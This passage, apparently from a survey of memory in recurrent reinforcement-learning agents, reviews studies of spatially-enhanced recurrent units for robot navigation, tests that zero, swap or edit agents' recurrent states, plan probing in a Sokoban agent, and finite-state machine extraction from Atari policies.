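In a spatially-enhanced recurrent unit (SRU), the factor applied to the old state can be negative or greater than 1, so the robot's latest movement can directly change how the old state contributes to the new one.

The first test of the idea did not use reinforcement learning. At each step, a network received a landmark's position relative to the robot, a label of 0 or 1, and the robot's movement since the previous step. At the end, it had to give every label and every landmark's position relative to the robot's final position. In a 15-step version, the LSTM and the SRU recalled all the labels, but the LSTM made much larger errors in the positions, especially for landmarks seen early. Mamba and S4, two newer designs known for long memory, did even worse on positions.

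This may help explain why an ordinary LSTM was enough for the blind agents. They received their own position in coordinates that stayed fixed throughout the episode, and they found walls by touch. Each collision therefore happened close to a position they already had, and its coordinates didn't change when they turned. A camera shows where things are relative to the agent, so an agent with vision has to convert those locations to fixed coordinates itself.

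### Navigation with spatially-enhanced memory

Yang and colleagues then used PPO to train simulated robots with wheeled legs. Each robot had a forward-facing depth camera with a range of 10 metres and received the goal's relative position at every step, so it only had to remember its surroundings. The table gives success rates over 4,800 episodes in 120 new environments. The full version of the SRU also has refined gates.

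| Memory | Overall | Stairs | Maze | Pits | Pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 61.0% | 35.7% | 68.1% | 66.7% | 73.6% |
| LSTM | 63.5% | 33.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| LSTM with the added factor | 76.5% | 79.3% | 75.9% | 74.1% | 76.7% |
| Full SRU | 78.9% | 82.8% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

The full SRU beat the LSTM by 15.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 23.5%. Adding the factor alone raised the LSTM's overall success rate by 13 points, and almost nine tenths of that came from the stairs. In the mazes, the gain was under 6 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the result on stairs to how much the steps hide from view. But the difference there may not be entirely due to memory, because the robot also has to learn to climb. A comparison agent with an explicit map also had trouble learning this unless it received more frequent rewards.

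On some journeys, LSTM robots failed in ways that poor spatial memory would cause. One shuttled between two points in a dead-end corridor, while an SRU robot left the corridor and found another way. In a real office with blocked passages, the LSTM robot again went back and forth between dead ends, while the SRU robot reached the goal. An LSTM robot also drove into a pit that it had seen before it turned, but this example doesn't reflect a large overall difference, because the two designs were less than 3 points apart across all the environments with pits.

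The added factor also helped much less without a special training method, in which Yang and colleagues trained two policies side by side and encouraged each to imitate the other. Without this method, the LSTM succeeded in 61.8% of episodes and the SRU in 65.7%, a gap of about 4 points. They suggest that a network learns to remember order and labels sooner than positions, and that PPO may then converge on a strategy that doesn't rely on positions. If so, an agent may not learn to store a layout even when its architecture allows it.

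The input to the memory mattered even more. The robots used an attention mechanism to pick out the relevant parts of the image before they entered the recurrent network. Replacing it with a simple average lowered the SRU's success rate from 78.9% to 50.5%. A recurrent agent may therefore forget a wall because its vision layers never passed on a useful description of it.

The best evidence that these agents need memory comes from a different comparison. Yang and colleagues took an existing design that received the last four depth images, covering less than a second, and gave it an SRU instead. With everything else unchanged, its success rate rose from 38.2% to 66.3%. This doesn't show what the memory contained, and they acknowledge that what their networks retain is unclear.

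A wider view seems to reduce the advantage. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) describes a walking robot with a laser scanner and a depth camera. Early experiments found no practical difference between a GRU and an SRU, and the researchers think the scanner's wider field of view is the likely reason. They don't report scores, but the result fits the idea that an agent remembers less of what it can easily see.

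### Several goals in one building

The robots in both navigation studies start each new goal with an empty memory. Remembering a layout is much more useful if the agent can use it for the next goal. For example, an agent that has passed through the kitchen could return there when asked to find an oven. *GOAT-Bench* (2024) tests this by giving agents a series of targets in the same building, and clears their memory between targets to see how that affects performance.

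Clearing the map of an agent that builds an explicit one lowered its success rate. The researchers concluded that the recurrent state of an agent trained end to end with reinforcement learning had failed to capture useful information about the building. This agent often kept exploring when it could have relied on what it had already seen.

Lack of incentive is a poor explanation here, because remembering the building would have shortened later searches. Difficulty storing positions is a better explanation, though the experiment didn't test it. *GLST* (2026), in which robots also visit one goal after another, points to the further problem that a single recurrent state has to meet the competing memory demands of exploring new areas and returning to known ones.

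## Erasing and editing the recurrent state

GOAT-Bench tested whether clearing an agent's memory between targets made its later searches worse. Other researchers have intervened in the middle of an episode by setting the recurrent state to zero, shrinking it slightly, replacing it with a state from another episode, or changing only the part that a probe reads. These edits can show whether the agent acts on what it has stored, but they can also mislead, since an unfamiliar state may itself change the agent's behavior.

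### Zeroing the state

Zeroing the state removes everything the agent has remembered since the episode began. If its actions stay the same, it either wasn't relying on its memory at that moment or could recover what it needed from the current observation.

A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because in training an all-zero state normally occurs only at the start of an episode, together with the starting views and positions. Suppose every training episode starts with the agent facing a wall, so the network learns to turn around whenever its state is zero. Zeroing the state at a junction could then make the agent turn around, even if it needed no memory to choose the right corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their memory-limit test, and Janny and colleagues reduced it on their robot by restarting the coordinates whenever they cleared the state.

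*MemJev* (2026) describes a robot controller with a recurrent visual memory. The controller succeeded in 57.3% of test episodes when trained with this memory, and in 38.2% when it only ever received the last eight frames. In a separate test, the researchers edited the state of the finished controller, either rebuilding it from the last eight frames at every decision or freezing it so that it stopped updating. Both edits made decisions less accurate when they depended on older evidence. The gap between the two trained versions shows how much memory adds when a controller can learn to work without it, while the drop after an edit also includes any disruption that the edit itself causes.

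### Swapping two states in a T-maze

Swapping recurrent states between episodes is often a fairer test than zeroing them, because the network produced the swapped states in real episodes. For example, a researcher could run two episodes in a T-maze with a 20-step corridor, one with a left cue at the start and one with a right cue. At step 10, the researcher pauses both episodes, exchanges their recurrent states, and lets them continue. Each new state fits its surroundings because both agents have gone equally far along the blank corridor.

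The table gives the success rate that each hypothesis predicts if the two cues are equally common. A turn counts as correct if it matches the cue that the agent itself saw.

| Hypothesis | No edit | State zeroed | Swap, same cue | Swap, opposite cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on the cue in its state | 100% | about 50% | 100% | 0% |
| The agent keeps near one wall and turns by that | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
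| The same, but an unfamiliar state makes it turn at random | 100% | about 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The agent ignores the cue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An agent might fail after its state is zeroed because it has lost the cue or because the unfamiliar state confuses it. The opposite-cue swap can separate these explanations, because an agent that acts on the cue in its state will turn right after a left cue and left after a right cue. The same-cue swap tests whether the exchange itself does harm. If the opposite-cue swap lowered success only to 50%, the agent might be confused, or its position might also record the cue, as was probably true of the fully recurrent robot in the double T-maze.

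The swap shows only that something in the state determines the turn, which could be a decision already made, such as "turn left", rather than a record of the cue. In a larger maze, a state from another episode may also contain a different position and route, so the agent may get lost for reasons unrelated to the goal. Ideally, the two episodes differ only in the fact being tested.

Unlike the state transplant of Wijmans and colleagues, this swap tests how a single network uses its own memory.

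### Clearing, swapping and blocking one memory

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to one agent, a Transformer that looks back over a block of at most 32 recent steps and carries a summary of everything earlier. After each block, the network computes a new summary of the same size from the old summary and the block. The summary thus works like a recurrent state that updates every 32 steps.

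The researchers trained it with an off-policy actor-critic method, which learns from stored episodes. The policy learns to choose actions that separate value networks rate highly and to imitate the better stored actions, so the method differs considerably from PPO. Each agent trained for 8 million steps, with three runs per task, and the tests used 256 new instances of each task.

In the Key-to-Door task, the agent searches a dark 8-by-8 room for a hidden key and then a hidden door, and repeats this in the same room for 500 steps. The agent completed 29.1 doors per task with the carried summary, and 2.0 when trained with the summary reset after every block. In a T-maze with a 128-cell corridor, the agent with the carried summary succeeded in 100% of episodes. The version without it always turned the same way and succeeded in 51.4%.

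The difference was much smaller in MazeRunner, where the agent has to reach three goals in a 15-by-15 maze with hidden walls. The agent reached 80% of the goals with the summary and 74% without it, so the last few steps were mostly enough. A GRU agent matched the agent with the carried summary in the other two tasks but reached only 64% of the goals in MazeRunner.

Wang, Xue and colleagues then cleared the trained agent's summary after every block, which removed the benefit of memory in every task. In long MazeRunner runs and in a card-counting task, the agent did much worse than the version trained without a carried summary. Both had access to the same recent steps, so missing information can't explain the difference. The agent had never had to learn a strategy based on recent steps alone, and clearing restored its starting summary at points where that summary had never appeared in training.

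The swap had the effect that the T-maze example predicts. Halfway through a Key-to-Door task, the researchers gave the agent the summary from another room. On its next attempt, the agent went first to where the key was in that other room far more often than it did with its own summary or a cleared one. It also completed fewer doors over the rest of the task than an agent whose summary they had cleared once. The key is invisible and the agent receives its own position, so this is good evidence that the agent stores a goal's location and acts on it.

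Another intervention left the summary in place but prevented the network from reading it when choosing actions. In Key-to-Door, this lowered the score to that of the version trained without a carried summary. All of these interventions were on the Transformer, so they don't show what the GRU agent stored.

### When a carried memory does harm

Wang, Xue and colleagues tested how memory holds up over time by letting each agent attempt the same MazeRunner map repeatedly for 4,000 steps, eight times the length of a training task. They either kept its memory throughout or wiped it after every attempt. The table gives the number of goals reached in the first and last 500 steps. The Memo agent adds new summaries to a growing store, while the agent with an additive summary adds each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it.

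| Memory | Kept, first 500 | Kept, last 500 | Wiped, first 500 | Wiped, last 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten summary | 25.0 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| GRU | 17.6 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Additive summary | 20.8 | 5.0 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Memo | 19.5 | 1.8 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Transformer with full history | 8.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

The GRU and the overwritten summary reached about three to four more goals per 500 steps when they kept their memory than when it was wiped. This gain may not come from remembering the layout, because MazeRunner also scrambles the controls. An agent with a wiped memory has to find out again which action moves it in which direction, and that alone could make it reach several fewer goals.

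For Memo and the additive summary, keeping the memory severely hurt the score in the long run, while wiping it kept the score steady. The MazeRunner training tasks contained a single attempt of at most 500 steps, so the kept memories went well beyond anything the networks had learned to read. The additive summary grew to tens of times the size of the overwritten one. Wiping the memory returned the networks to familiar conditions, whereas zeroing usually puts a network in an unfamiliar state. The Transformer with full history declined even when its memory was wiped, so old memories can't be the only reason for its decline.

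Outdated information can also hurt performance. In another test, the Key-to-Door layout changed every 500 steps, with no reset of the agent's memory. The agent with the overwritten summary completed a door in 34% of the new rooms, compared with 72% for the version without a carried summary. It still averaged 9.4 doors per new room, compared with 1.9 for the other version, because once it had found a door it could return to it. Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest that information from the previous room biased its search, though they didn't identify which information.

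### Shrinking the state by 1%

A much smaller edit avoids most of the unfamiliarity. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made an early attempt of this kind with A3C agents that received one game frame at a time and had an LSTM with 256 units. They shrank the LSTM's cell state $c$ by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. Adapted from the paper's measure for parts of an image, the size of the effect is

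$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(c) - z(0.99\,c)\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of scores from which the network computes its action probabilities.

In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The role of memory in Space Invaders was less clear. Greydanus and colleagues called the results preliminary, because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance just before the ball arrives. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so even if the policy does depend on memory, it might use only the last frame or two.

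The measure can also miss memory. An LSTM passes its cell values through $\tanh$, which is nearly flat for large values. Shrinking a cell value from 0.5 to 0.495 changes $\tanh c$ by about 0.004, but shrinking it from 4 to 3.96 changes $\tanh c$ by only 0.00006. A cell that stores a cue as a large value may therefore seem unimportant, even if reversing its sign would make the agent turn the other way.

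Small changes may also fade before they can affect a later decision. Li and colleagues ran pairs of episodes that differed only in a tiny disturbance and tracked the distance $\delta_k$ between them after $k$ steps. The average growth rate is roughly

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k}.$$

Over 1,000 steps, the rate was typically negative for trained agents, including a GRU agent trained with PPO on Jumper, and positive for random networks. At a rate of −0.01, for example, less than 1% of a disturbance would remain after 500 steps. A small edit with no lasting effect or a low Recall Density is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use its memory.

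### Editing a plan in Sokoban

To change one fact while disturbing the rest of the state as little as possible, a researcher can edit the state along a direction found by a linear probe. If the probe scores a future action as $p \cdot h$, the smallest change that raises the score to at least $\alpha$ gives

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}.$$

With $p = (3, 4)$ and $h = (1, 0)$, the score is 3. To raise it to 8, the formula adds $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the state.

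In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used this method on an agent trained with IMPALA. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network runs its three LSTM layers three times per move. Each layer's state is laid out like the 10-by-10 board, with 64 numbers per square.

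For each square, the main probe predicted the direction, if any, in which a box would next move from there. The researchers then edited the state at every step to make the probe predict a different direction, and checked whether the agent's behavior changed to match. The table also includes three other probes. A probe's F1 score is high if it finds most of the true cases with few false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
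|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be pushed | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The information in the third row is decodable, but there isn't good evidence that the agent uses it. The probe could often identify the next box, but editing the state along the probe's direction rarely changed which box the agent pushed. The decoding and editing results agree much better for the direction of boxes.

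The best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent didn't follow edits that would have trapped a box against a wall. That is reasonable, but three tries also make accidental success more likely. The strength of the edit also mattered. Adding a fixed multiple of $p$ made the agent act at random. Even with the formula above, a strong edit could do the same and a weak one could have no effect, so the researchers tried several strengths and reported the best.

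The recurrent state carries forward a plan, the partial result of earlier computation. It doesn't need to store the layout, because the whole board is visible at every step. When the agent had six extra steps at the start to process an unchanged board, it solved 4.7% more levels. In principle, a feedforward network with enough computation could work out the same plan from the current picture. The agent therefore uses its recurrent state without needing it in the way that a T-maze agent needs a record of the cue.

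The agent can also replace an edited plan. On an almost empty level, edits during the first four steps led it along a chosen path, but it switched to a path with fewer turns once the edits stopped. When two routes were equally good, a single edit on the first step committed it to either one. A temporary edit may therefore have no lasting effect because the agent finds a better option, even though it acts on the edited information.

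*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar results for an agent of the same design. Intervening on the agent's decoded plans changed its behaviour, and the plans appeared at the same stage of training as its ability to benefit from extra computation.

A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found the plan without a probe. The state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, and 59 of them represent future paths. A high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Editing channels that hold only the next action worked in up to 99.7% of cases, which is less surprising because those channels feed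 directly into the choice of action.

This study also used a gentler form of zeroing. The researchers set a channel's previous value to zero, then let the network recompute the channel from one observation and the unaltered channels. This removed what the channel had carried over while keeping its values closer to those seen in training. Zeroing the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Zeroing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while zeroing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Since these last two tests erased the same number of channels, general damage is a poor explanation for the difference.

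### Reusing computation in changing mazes

In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) tested whether keeping such intermediate results helps while a maze changes. Their agent sees the whole maze and refines its recurrent state over several internal rounds before each move. One version starts each step with the state it reached in the previous step, and the other starts with a random vector.

They trained both versions with DQN, a value-based method, and passed no gradient from one environment step to the next, so the training never directly taught the network to store information for later steps. In one environment, four rooms connect through four doorways, one of which is always closed. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the closed doorway changes. In the other environment, the walls differ between episodes, and each of five doors has a 5% chance per step of opening or closing.

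Both versions reached the goal in about 99% of episodes in both environments, and their average paths were close to the optimum of roughly ten steps. The agent therefore did not need to keep its state to succeed, as expected when everything is in view. In the random mazes, the version that kept its state learned faster in four of five training runs, but a result at least that favourable would occur about 19% of the time if the two versions learned equally fast.

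The kept state also started each step closer to the value it would settle on, and it had further to move when a door had changed. Dang and Rawlinson interpret this as a sign that the agent reuses its earlier plan. But in the random mazes, at least one door changes in only about 23% of steps, so successive pictures are usually very similar. Almost any process that settles on an answer to the current picture would finish sooner if it started from its answer to the previous one. A better test would be to replace the kept state with one that contained a route through a different door.

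### Turning policies into finite-state machines

Another approach replaces the recurrent state with a simpler memory that a person can inspect in full. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained GRU agents with A3C on six Atari games. They then inserted small networks that force every number passing through them to be −1, 0 or 1, one for the recurrent state and one for the features of the image. By recording which combinations occurred and merging those that behaved identically, they obtained a finite-state machine. It has a list of states, each with an action, and a rule

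$$\hat h_t = \hat\delta(\hat h_{t-1}, \hat o_t)$$

for moving between them. If the next state depends only on the observation $\hat o_t$, the policy has no memory. If it depends only on the previous state, the policy ignores the screen.

The table gives the range over four versions of each machine, which differed in how many numbers the inserted networks could use.

| Game | States | Distinct observations | Original score | Machine's score |
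|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 13–14 | 79–119 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 8–11 | 27–30 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The Pong agent used no memory. Its smallest machine has three states, one for each action, and each observation leads to the same state whatever came before. The Freeway agent always moved up. The Bowling agent ignored the screen and played a fixed opening followed by a repeating sequence of actions, which works because these versions of the games contain no randomness. The policies for Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders used both memory and the screen.

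An agent's sensitivity to changes in its recurrent state doesn't show that the game requires memory. Greydanus and colleagues found that disturbing a Pong agent's memory had the largest effect just before the ball arrived, but the Pong agent that Koul and colleagues studied could win every point without memory. The findings don't contradict each other, because the two agents had different networks. Zeroing the state could also mislead in Bowling. It would probably restart the agent's fixed sequence and ruin the score, although the state records only how far through the sequence the agent is and nothing it has seen.

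Koul and colleagues also tested the method on small networks trained by imitation, in tasks where they knew the correct machine. It recovered the smallest possible machine in 11 of 12 cases. The method is less reliable in rare situations. In Breakout, for example, the machine failed to press the button needed to continue after clearing the first set of bricks. A later paper, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also fits its machines to a sample of the original policy's decisions, so its method too has little information about situations missing from the sample.

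Counting the states in a finite-state machine extracted from a recurrent navigation agent can directly test memory. In a T-maze where the agent can only move forward, a machine that always turns correctly needs at least two states at every point in the corridor, one for each cue. If the extracted machine has only one state at some point in the corridor, it does not retain the cue.
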